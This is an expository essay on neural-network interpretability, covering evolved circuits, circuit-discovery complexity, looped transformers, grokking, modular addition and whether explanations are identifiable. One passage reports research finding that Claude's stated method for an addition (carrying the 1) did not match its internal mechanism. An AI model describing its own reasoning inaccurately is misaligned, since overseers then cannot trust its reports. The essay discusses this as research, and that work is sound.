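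### A circuit that nobody designed

Benster's plan works best if parts affect one another only through their connections. Engineers take great care to make this true of chips, but it may not be true of a circuit that nobody designed. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, produced such a circuit by imitating natural selection on a chip made of cells that software can reconfigure.

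The circuit had to use a block of 100 cells to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It had no clock, and each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to time. Thompson began with 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip, and bred new ones from the most successful, with occasional random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit had no visible errors.

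To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and kept each one fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. The circuit also depended on its location and temperature. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

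The wiring diagram was enough to reproduce the behaviour of the 6502, but not that of Thompson's circuit, which also depended on some of the physics of the silicon. A low-level description fixes behaviour only if it includes everything that affects it. Later experiments showed how most of Thompson's circuit worked, including the unwired cells, which adjusted the timing of nearby signals. But they didn't show how the circuit kept track of the length of each pulse, and neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips worked.

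Trained neural networks are easier to study in this respect because their weights and architecture specify every influence that one unit has on another. Researchers don't need to worry about hidden electrical effects, but they may still be wrong about what each part does. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), methods for finding circuits usually assume that each of the smallest parts performs exactly one operation. If a unit contributes to several operations, a description of its role in only one will be incomplete.

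### When the function is simpler than the mechanism

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, uses Thompson's circuit to argue for starting with functions. (He gives its size as 37 logic gates, not the 32 cells in Thompson's paper.) In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he suggests that brains probably do some useful things in ways that are impossible to understand in practice. But he argues that people can still work out what a useful brain circuit does and write a program that does the same thing.

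Byrnes's main example is the group of neurons that produces rhythms in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. After decades of research, scientists still can't fully explain how it works, yet Byrnes says he could program a regular rhythm in a single line of Python. He similarly expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to discover than the complete workings of a worm with 100 neurons. We know roughly what human intelligence does, but any detail of the worm might be an accident or an adaptation to some rare event.

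Byrnes also gives two mathematical examples of simple systems whose behaviour nobody could explain when he was writing. One was the fifth *busy beaver* number, the largest number of 1s that a very simple computing machine with five internal states can write before it stops. Finding it requires knowing which of these machines ever stop. The other was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

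Mathematicians have since settled both. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that the fifth busy beaver number is 4,098. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI described in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The community behind the proof checker Lean certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. These examples no longer show that a simple system can remain unexplained despite every attempt. Byrnes's broader point about busy beavers still holds, because the standard axioms of mathematics can't determine the busy beaver number for large enough machines. He never relied heavily on either example, and he expected the Riemann hypothesis to have an explanation.

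He treats premise 1 as an advantage. Because one function has many implementations, an engineer who wants a rhythm doesn't need to copy how the lobster produces one. But this helps only people who want to build something with the same function. Someone who wants to know how the lobster's rhythm will respond to a drug still has to study the animal's neurons.

Byrnes also limits his claim to the *useful* part of what a circuit does. An instinct might help an animal in 500 situations and harm it in 499 others, and there may be no simple description of when it helps and when it harms. Researchers who examine a trained network for dangerous behaviour have a similar problem, because they are often looking for responses that serve no useful purpose.

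### The cost of finding a circuit

Finding the parts of a neural network behind a behaviour may take too long, even with a complete description of the network. A network with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of units, or about 10³⁰. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether any method could avoid searching through so many.

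In a simple feedforward network, a *sufficient circuit* is a set of units that still gives the network's output when we remove all the others. The basic problem is to find a sufficient circuit no larger than a set size, if one exists, for a given network and a single input.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. No known method for solving NP-complete problems always stays reasonably fast as the problems grow, and a fast method for one would give fast methods for all of them. The problem stays hard even if the network has only a few layers, or if we accept a circuit that is only close to the smallest. They also proved that it is hard to find a small set of units whose removal changes the output, or a small set whose values, when copied in from a run on another input, make the network give that input's output.

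But checking a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick. If someone suggests a sufficient circuit for one input, we can remove the other units, run what is left and compare the outputs. A researcher with a good hypothesis may therefore avoid most of the search. This fits Jonas and Kording's remark that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could propose it.

This advantage largely disappears if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Checking even one proposed circuit could then involve an enormous number of inputs, and this version of the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits match a network on test examples but not on other inputs.

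These results concern the worst case, so trained networks could have some regular structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues say that the evidence so far suggests otherwise, but that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. They also found easier versions of the problem. For example, a fast method can find a sufficient circuit that contains at least one unit it needs, though its other units may be unnecessary.

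### How small is small enough?

Settling for an easier version of the problem can change the explanation. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Its six parts compute

v₁ = x₂
v₂ = v₃ = x₁
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of the values it combines are 1. The network combines all six parts this way. Any value combined with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂.

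Hadad and colleagues define four increasingly strict standards for a minimal circuit. Here is one circuit that meets each:

| Standard | Requirement | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of its parts breaks it | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
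| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

A common way to find circuits is to remove one part at a time and keep each removal that doesn't change the output. Here, that method would remove v₆ and then stop, because removing any other single part changes the output. It would not reveal that v₁ alone is enough.

The two smallest circuits in the table also suggest different explanations. The circuit with v₁ copies x₂, while the one with v₂ and v₄ mixes x₁ into x₂ and then cancels x₁ out. Both explanations correctly describe how part of the network can produce the output. The complete wiring determines the function, but we need another standard to choose an explanation.

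Hadad and colleagues also tested their methods on image-recognition networks. Circuits found by other, sample-based methods stopped matching the network after extremely small changes to the input. Hadad and colleagues' methods produced circuits whose output provably stays close to the network's throughout a chosen range of inputs. Proving this takes more computation than testing samples, but the proof also covers untested inputs in that range.

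### The dispute over reverse engineering AI

Some critics think researchers should give up trying to explain AI models from the parts upward. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers should begin with large-scale patterns, as people who study other complex systems do. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists rarely explain behaviour by measuring each neuron's contribution.

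Critics of this approach also doubt that an explanation could be both accurate and short. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while people can keep only about a paragraph in mind. A summary that short would leave out unusual cases, where the risks often lie. If a short summary did capture everything, the model could probably have been much simpler.

The power programs show that size alone doesn't determine whether a program has a short description. A table of fourth powers for every 32-bit number would take up about 69 gigabytes, yet "x⁴" describes it completely. A much simpler program could replace it, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. But a table of random numbers the same size would have no short description. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument depends on how much of a model is like the random table, and they can't determine that from the size of its weights.

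Critics of working upward from parts have more direct evidence in the field's past results. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a model's decision, but a 2020 study found that its results barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. In 2021, researchers found a unit in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded most to quite different sentences. A team at Google DeepMind spent months analysing one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the units they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

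In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers said they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, partly because these did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". They prefer *representation engineering*, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many units, and say they have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. Representation engineering still involves looking inside the model, so the disagreement is mainly about which parts or patterns to study.

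Defenders of reverse engineering interpret the record differently. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) acknowledges widespread scepticism but says that the number of successes is growing fast. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He also argues that interpretability could help scientists learn from models that predict DNA and protein sequences well but give people little biological insight. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron, and that the comparison therefore favours their approach.

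*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a July 2026 review, takes a middle position. It cites narrow behaviours that researchers have explained with small circuits, such as *indirect object identification* (for example, completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"). These cases are evidence that at least some mechanisms are regular enough to reverse-engineer. The review also warns that automatic methods still have to trade reliability for speed, much as the complexity results suggest.

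The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* is more cautious about larger behaviours. Researchers may find a component that retrieves facts about Paris, for example, without knowing whether other components do the same job. Most methods explain why a model produced a particular *token* (a word or piece of a word), and behaviour that develops over a long answer is still difficult to explain. The survey finds a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and reliably controlling a model or guaranteeing its safety.

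This argument is hard to settle, partly because the field has no agreed definition of success. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers believe networks have mechanistic descriptions that people can understand, but don't yet share a formal definition of one. It suggests that a theory of how mechanisms form during training could help make the field's assumptions precise.

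Other researchers, who call their approach pragmatic, would keep the tools for looking inside models but judge them by how useful they are for practical safety tasks, such as detecting deception. This makes failure easier to recognise and doesn't require a complete explanation of the network.

Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that researchers will abandon work that improves understanding but doesn't immediately raise a score. They also point out that a useful tool may explain very little. For instance, researchers have trained language models to describe another model's activations in words. These descriptions could help people monitor the model, but they can include reasoning that isn't in the activations.

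## Loops, repeated layers and memorised answers in neural networks

A trained network can contain something like each of our power programs. It can reuse one step, repeat a step in several places, or store a set of answers. The architecture determines whether a true loop is possible, and training determines what the layers do.

### One pass or several

A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, runs each layer once for every token it produces, and each layer has its own weights. If an answer requires the same step twice, the network needs one copy of that step in an earlier layer and another in a later one, much as program B (the unrolled code) needs four lines that multiply by x.

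The model can avoid the copies by writing down its intermediate results. After it writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", all its layers run again with that text as part of the input. The layers that found the first fact can then look up another fact about Lennon. Researchers call these steps a *chain of thought*.

A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. If h₀ is the input in numerical form, and each g is a block of one or more layers, the two designs compute

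standard: h₁ = g₁(h₀), h₂ = g₂(h₁), h₃ = g₃(h₂), …
looped: h₁ = g(h₀), h₂ = g(h₁), h₃ = g(h₂), …

A standard transformer with enough layers could compute exactly what a looped one computes in a fixed number of passes, just as a feedforward network can copy a recurrent one. But it would have to learn the same weights separately in every block.

Looping lets a small model do more computation for each token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes Ouro, a family of looped language models that run the same layers four times. Versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched standard models with up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. Controlled experiments suggested that the looped models were better at using their knowledge, but didn't store more of it.

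### Looking up two facts in a row

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) explains why a transformer without a loop can fail to use a fact it has stored. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a standard transformer first finds John Lennon in its early layers, and then Yoko Ono in later ones. If only the early layers store the fact about Lennon's wife, the network has already passed them by the time it finds Lennon, so it can't use the fact.

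They tested this with an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. The training data contained 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-step combinations, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a combination. Standard transformers with four or eight layers never learned to combine these held-out facts, but a four-layer block that ran twice did. It first memorised the training examples, then learned to make new combinations of facts it had already seen in combinations, and only after much more training learned to combine the held-out ones.

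*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how an eight-layer transformer failed on similar data. The lower layers found the intermediate entity correctly. But when the network learned a single fact, its lower layers found the answer by about layer 5, so the upper layers did little more than convert it into output and never had to learn the fact.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on the held-out facts, presented as internal activations rather than words. The network became much better at combining them. Making the upper four layers share weights with the lower four also raised accuracy, from near chance to 97% when only the second fact was held out and to 84% when both were. On sentences made from real facts in Wikidata, a public database, the looped model scored 79% and 66% in the same two cases.

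Sharing weights isn't always enough. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a plain looped transformer answered at most 1.2% of such questions. Their main training set had only two combinations for each fact used in them, compared with about seven in the other two studies. They suspected that the second pass received the intermediate entity in an unfamiliar form. When they converted it back into the form in which entities normally enter the network, two of their three designs answered almost every question.

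Program A can loop because each multiplication produces a number, which the next multiplication can take as input. If the first pass left its result in another format, the second pass would fail.

Even Zhang and Chen's two successful designs had trouble when trained to predict every token, as language models are, instead of only the answer. One failed completely, and the other reached high accuracy in most runs but later lost some of it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes failures in standard models that learn new facts by fine-tuning (further training) to a similar mismatch. Fine-tuning stores a fact in a form the model can output as an answer, but the second step needs it in a form it can use as an entity.

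The problem also appears in much larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The models read three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then answered a question that required combining two of these facts. They had to answer without writing out the intermediate step, and none reliably beat guessing. They were almost perfect on questions that required only one fact. Larger models with more training may do better.

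### Do later layers repeat earlier ones?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for repeated work in standard language models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. They skipped layers one at a time and measured the effect on the rest of the network. Layers in the second half mattered for predicting the current token, but they had little effect on one another or on later tokens. The models didn't seem to use more layers for questions with more steps.

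Csordás and colleagues concluded that the later layers mostly refine a prediction. They also compared a shallow Qwen model with a deeper one and found that layers at the same relative depth corresponded best. The deeper model seemed to spread the same work over more layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process, in which early layers guess common words and later layers replace them with words that fit the context.

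This is more like a series of corrections to one answer than like program B, in which every line applies the same operation to a new value. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) shows that layers with similar activations may do different computations, so we can't identify repeated steps from similar activations alone.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four looped models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. They found that each pass often went through the same broad stages that a standard model goes through between its first and last layers. In three of the models, the activations soon settled into a fixed cycle, so further passes changed very little. In the fourth, Ouro, the activations kept drifting.

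Once a recurrent model has settled, its behaviour in later passes doesn't show how it reached the answer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that skipping one of these passes has no effect, and that consecutive passes look alike, whatever happened earlier. Researchers looking for an algorithm need to examine the passes before the model settles.

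### What happens on each pass

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which every intermediate step has a known answer. The network reads a shuffled list of the links between 16 points arranged in a ring and must report which point a given number of hops leads to. The researchers compared a four-layer block run eight times with a standard 32-layer transformer.

With identical training settings, the looped network learned the task in all five attempts and the standard one in none. The standard network succeeded in four of five attempts when training adjusted the weights more slowly, but it appeared to use a different method. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the intermediate points from each network's activations. The looped network advanced about one hop per pass. In the standard network, on a walk of four hops, the classifiers could read none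 of the points until about layer 26, then all of them within a few layers.

The team also performed an interchange intervention, as we did when we replaced x² in the power programs. Partway through a run of the looped network, they copied in activations from a run with a different starting point. If they did this late enough, the network completed the other walk and output its endpoint.

But sharing weights doesn't guarantee that every pass performs the same operation. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped networks on a similar task, rewarding only the final answer. One network mostly moved one point per pass on some walks and two on others. The researchers then froze a network's weights and learned small adjustments to the activations entering its block. One adjustment made the next pass move one point 99.6% of the time, and another made it move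 two points 98.2% of the time. Like a loop body containing an `if` statement, the block could perform different operations depending on its input.

### From memorising to calculating

The best-known example of a network replacing stored answers with a general method comes from *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round to 0 at 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered those pairs correctly but failed on the rest, as a lookup table would. After thousands more rounds of training, it rapidly learned to answer nearly all the others. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

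Nanda and colleagues began by working out how the trained network added. It represented each number as a position on a few circles. As the number increased, the position moved round each circle at a different speed, or *frequency*. The network then combined the positions of the two numbers to get the position of their sum. Most of the useful activity was at five frequencies, so the researchers could separate the general method from the memorised answers.

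They went back through training and measured the network's error in two ways. In one test, they removed the activity at the five key frequencies, leaving mainly what the network had memorised. In the other, they kept only those frequencies, leaving mainly the general method.

| Rounds of training | Without the key frequencies | With only the key frequencies | Complete network on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
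| up to about 1,400 | good on the training pairs | poor | poor |
| about 1,400 to 9,400 | gets worse on the training pairs | improves | still poor |
| about 9,400 to 14,000 | poor | good | improves rapidly |

The general method developed gradually, long before the network did well on new pairs. Midway through training, the network contained both a partial table of memorised answers and a partial calculation, and the table interfered with its answers to new pairs. A penalty on large weights during training eventually removed most of the table.

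### The clock and the pizza

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks could use two methods for modular addition, which they called the clock and the pizza. Both place a number a on a circle at the point

E_a = (cos(2πa/p), sin(2πa/p)),

where p is the number at which the sums wrap round. The clock adds the two angles, which gives the point for a + b. The pizza takes the average of the two points, which by a standard trigonometric identity is

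½(E_a + E_b) = cos(π(a − b)/p) · (cos(π(a + b)/p), sin(π(a + b)/p)).

The last part of this formula gives a direction that depends only on a + b. The first part can shrink the point towards the centre of the circle or move it to the opposite side. Here is how the two methods work on a 12-hour dial:

| Sum | Clock: total angle | Pizza: midpoint of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 7 | 150° + 210° = 360°, so 12 | on the line between 12 and 6, near 6 |
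| 11 + 1 | 330° + 30° = 360°, so 12 | on the line between 12 and 6, near 12 |
| 2 + 4 | 60° + 120° = 180°, so 6 | on the line between 3 and 9, near 3 |
| 3 + 9 | 90° + 270° = 360°, so 12 | exactly at the centre |

The pizza method reads the answer from the line that the midpoint falls on. It is named after the slices that these lines cut the dial into. If the two numbers are opposite each other, as 3 and 9 are, the midpoint is at the centre and gives no information about the answer. A pizza network can avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

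Zhong and colleagues could switch between the methods by changing the training settings, and sometimes found both in the same network. This looked like strong evidence that networks could learn different algorithms for the same simple task.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a more abstract algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after an ancient result about remainders. Suppose an unknown number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 meets both, so the unknown number is 10.

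According to McCracken and colleagues, networks combine clues in a similar way. Each unit in the first layer has a frequency and responds to a group of numbers that are close together on the corresponding circle. If the network uses m frequencies f₁, f₂, …, f_m, then the score for a possible answer k is roughly

cos(2πf₁(k − a − b)/n) + cos(2πf₂(k − a − b)/n) + … + cos(2πf_m(k − a − b)/n),

where n is the number at which sums wrap round. For the right answer, every term is 1, so the score is m. A wrong answer may score nearly 1 at one frequency but is unlikely to do so at all of them. The number of frequencies needed to separate right from wrong therefore grows only with the logarithm of n.

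The team found this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler feedforward networks. They also replaced individual units with the smooth waves their theory predicted, and the networks usually remained accurate. In deeper transformers, some units in later layers needed a more complicated formula.

Whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include in the description. They compute different intermediate values, so an interchange intervention designed for one would not generally work on the other. But both combine several periodic clues and select the number that fits them all, which a lookup table does not do. Similarly, "multiply earlier results together until you reach x⁴" describes B and C but not D.

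The abstract description is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will need for larger n. To predict which pairs of numbers will be hardest for a network, we also need to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models learn addition from text, along with everything else, and their methods are less tidy. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. One group of features estimates that the answer is in the low nineties. Another group uses the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines these two results to get 95.

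This method has a small lookup table inside a larger calculation. There are only 100 pairs of final digits, so the model can store the answers for all of them and use them for numbers of any size. The same digit features helped the model work out the year in which a volume of a scientific journal appeared. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match the mechanism.

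Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 about several other language models. They found many units that each responded to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or one that leaves a particular remainder when divided by a given number. Each unit made the matching answers slightly more likely, and together the units usually made the right answer the most likely. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

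In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied some of the same models and found that the models represented numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line that represents size. They argued that the models add by a version of the clock method. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because a unit that responds to every tenth number could be described as a rule of thumb in one and as part of a circle in the other.

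### Why longer inputs help to reveal a loop

Programs A and B give the same answers when n is 4, but only A can compute x⁵, by running its loop once more. We can test a network the same way, by giving it problems that need more steps than those in its training data. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, while a looped one can make extra passes with the same weights.

Kohli and colleagues trained looped networks on chains of up to 12 facts. The networks did poorly on longer chains when they ran for the same number of passes as in training, but the best of them could handle chains of 19 when given more passes. Too many passes made the answers worse, which researchers call *overthinking*. Program A avoids this because it checks its counter and stops.

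Zhang, Hu and colleagues found looped networks that worked through a list in order. Each item was a rearrangement of a few objects, and the network had to give the combined result after each one. Successful networks solved a fixed number of items per pass, and that number depended on training. Networks trained with half as many passes as items learned to solve about two per pass. In one group of networks, average accuracy on lists of 32 items was 69% after 8 passes and 97% after 16, but fell to 78% after 48.

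The same team also trained four looped networks to keep a running total of the digits in 32-digit binary strings, and tested them on longer strings.

| Length of string | First network | Second network | Third and fourth networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 128 | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| 256 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The figures show how often a network got every digit of its answer right.)

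A loop in the architecture doesn't guarantee that training will make good use of it. All four networks had the same architecture and were perfect at the training length, so only the longer strings showed that two had learned a more general method. Even those two failed at length 256, so their method was not fully general.

A network can succeed on longer inputs without containing a loop. A standard transformer can combine information from any number of tokens in a single layer, so it can count the letters in a long string without extra layers. It needs more layers only if each step of the computation depends on the result of the one before.

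### Turning a transformer back into a program

RASP is a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Some researchers have conjectured that transformers can handle inputs longer than those they were trained on if a short RASP program can solve the task. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tested whether trained transformers contain such programs.

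They first simplify one of the network's standard operations, then translate the network into a version of RASP. The resulting program behaves like the network but can be enormous. They then delete every part they can without changing the output much, and replace the remaining tables of learned numbers with simple named operations where possible. They accept the program if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

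For example, they trained two transformers to find the most common letter in a string. The smaller one translated into a program of 56 lines, and the larger one into a program of 16,201,616 lines. Both programs shrank to three lines, which count the letters and choose the most common one. The program for a network trained to copy strings without repeated symbols searches the original string for the symbol it has just written, then writes the symbol that follows it.

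This resembles the tools that turn repeated code back into loops. An ordinary circuit diagram for copying would need a separate connection for every position where the next symbol could be, while a RASP program covers them all with one instruction, for strings of any length the network can handle.

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on short inputs and tested them on inputs up to three times as long.

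| Type of task | Handled longer inputs | Program found for these | Did not handle longer inputs | Program found for these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Recognising patterns in strings | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

These results support the link between short programs and longer inputs, but the method found no program for five of the successful networks. Those networks may work in a way that RASP can't express briefly, or the simplifications may have changed them too much. The networks were also small, and each learned only one task. A language model as a whole is unlikely to have a short RASP program, though it might contain short programs for particular jobs.

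### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued in 2021 that the variety of possible implementations may matter less for difficult tasks, because fewer networks can solve them and those that do are more likely to resemble one another. They call this the *contravariance principle*. If it is true, what researchers learn about one capable network will often apply to others, and perhaps to brains.

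The power programs show how this could happen. All five return 81 for 3⁴. Requiring correct fourth powers for x from 0 to 9 excludes E, and requiring them for every whole number also excludes D. If we also require every exponent, only A is left of the five. But a program that uses repeated squaring, computing x¹³ as x⁸ · x⁴ · x, would also meet this requirement. A limit on running time could exclude A and keep this faster program. Harder requirements therefore reduce the number of solutions without necessarily leaving only one.

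Several of the results above fit the principle. McCracken and colleagues found the same abstract method in different architectures, and Huang and colleagues often extracted similar programs from networks that started with different random weights. The shallow and deep Qwen models also divided their work in similar ways.

Other results count against it, at least as a claim about algorithms. Sesodia and colleagues' looped and standard networks learned the same task but found the intermediate points in different ways. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that standard transformers tend to combine a list of rearrangements in parallel, whereas looped ones work through it in order. Even two of their looped networks differed, since one repaired a stored result after the researchers corrupted it and another kept the error. Huang and colleagues found two different programs for one of their copying tasks.

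So far, the evidence for convergence is strongest when we describe the methods broadly or compare networks with similar architectures and training. Most of these tasks are also much simpler than those Cao and Yamins had in mind, and their principle predicts more variety on simple tasks. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that more capable vision and language models represent their inputs in more similar ways. That comes closer to testing the principle on hard tasks, but two networks can represent their inputs similarly and still process them in different steps.

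## How many explanations fit one trained network

Different networks can learn the same task by different methods. Even for a single trained network with fixed weights, several conflicting explanations can all meet the standards that researchers use.

### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if, given their assumptions, enough data would narrow it down to one value. Suppose we want to know what two people each weigh, but we can only weigh them together. More readings would give us a more precise total, but we still couldn't work out each person's weight, so the two weights aren't identifiable.

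*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria in use. Researchers rarely say that an explanation is identifiable, but they often write as if it is, for instance by referring to "the circuit" for a task.

Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as an algorithm and the place in the network that carries it out. Two explanations conflict if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but their algorithms differ or the same algorithm is in different places. So a description of program A as a loop doesn't conflict with a description of the transistors that run it.

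### Circuit first or algorithm first

Researchers search for explanations in two main ways. They can find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network.

In the circuit-first approach, they look for a part of the network that gives the same outputs as the whole. The *circuit error* is the share of inputs on which the two disagree:

error(S) = 1 − (1/|X|) · Σₓ [S(x) = g(x)].

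Here X is the set of inputs, g(x) is the network's output and S(x) is the circuit's. The square brackets count as 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose we delete one multiplication from program B and treat the rest as a circuit. It returns x³, which equals x⁴ only when x is 0 or 1. Its error is 0.8 on the integers from 0 to 9, but 0 if we test it only on 0 and 1.

The next step is to interpret the circuit's units. This takes a mapping, τ, that translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, such as "above 0.5 means 1, and anything else means 0". The mapping is *consistent* if we get the same value whether we run the network and then translate, or translate and then run the algorithm:

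τ(N(h)) = A(τ(h)).

In this formula, h stands for the activations of some earlier units, N(h) for the activation the network computes from them, and A for the matching step of the algorithm.

In the algorithm-first approach, researchers guess an algorithm and look for units that behave like its variables. They test each guess with interchange interventions, which we used on the power programs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network's output is the one the algorithm predicts:

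IIA = (1/|X|²) · Σ_b Σ_s [N(b, V←s) = A(b, v←s)].

The network runs on input b, but the units V, which supposedly hold the variable v, are set to the activations they had on input s. The algorithm also runs on b, with v set to the value it had on s. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 means that the algorithm correctly predicted the network's output for every swap tested.

Suppose someone claims that program B squares x twice. If we run B on b and replace x² with its value from a run on s, the claim predicts s⁴, but B returns s² · b². For inputs from 0 to 9, the two results are equal only when s is 0 or s equals b, which is 19 of the 100 pairs. The claim therefore has an IIA of 0.19, although it correctly predicts B's output whenever nothing is replaced.

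### An exclusive-or network

Méloux and colleagues tested both approaches on networks small enough for a computer to check every circuit. One had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned exclusive-or (XOR), which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Eighty-five circuits in the network had zero error. They had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. Two candidate algorithms also fitted the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, at 159 places between them. The tests therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or where it was.

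A circuit can have several interpretations because a unit has many possible activations, while a logic gate has only two values. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. The first unit in this circuit is most active when both inputs are 0, and least active when both are 1. What it seems to compute depends on where we draw the line between low and high:

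| Inputs | Activation | Line at −0.003 | Line at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | highest | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | in between | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | lowest | 0 | 0 |
| Apparent gate | | "not both" | "neither" |

A second unit in the same layer behaves similarly. In half of the interpretations, the first unit computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", and in the other half the two functions are switched.

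Some of the 24 interpretations differ much less than this. Write P for "not both" and Q for "neither". Two of the interpretations are

not (P → Q)
not ((P or Q) → (P → Q)),

where the arrow means "implies". If neither input is 1, then they can't both be 1, so "P or Q" always has the same value as P. The second formula therefore contains a step that never affects the answer. By Moschovakis's strict definition, the two formulas might be different algorithms, but most programmers would probably say that one is a clumsy version of the other. A coarser standard of sameness would make the total smaller.

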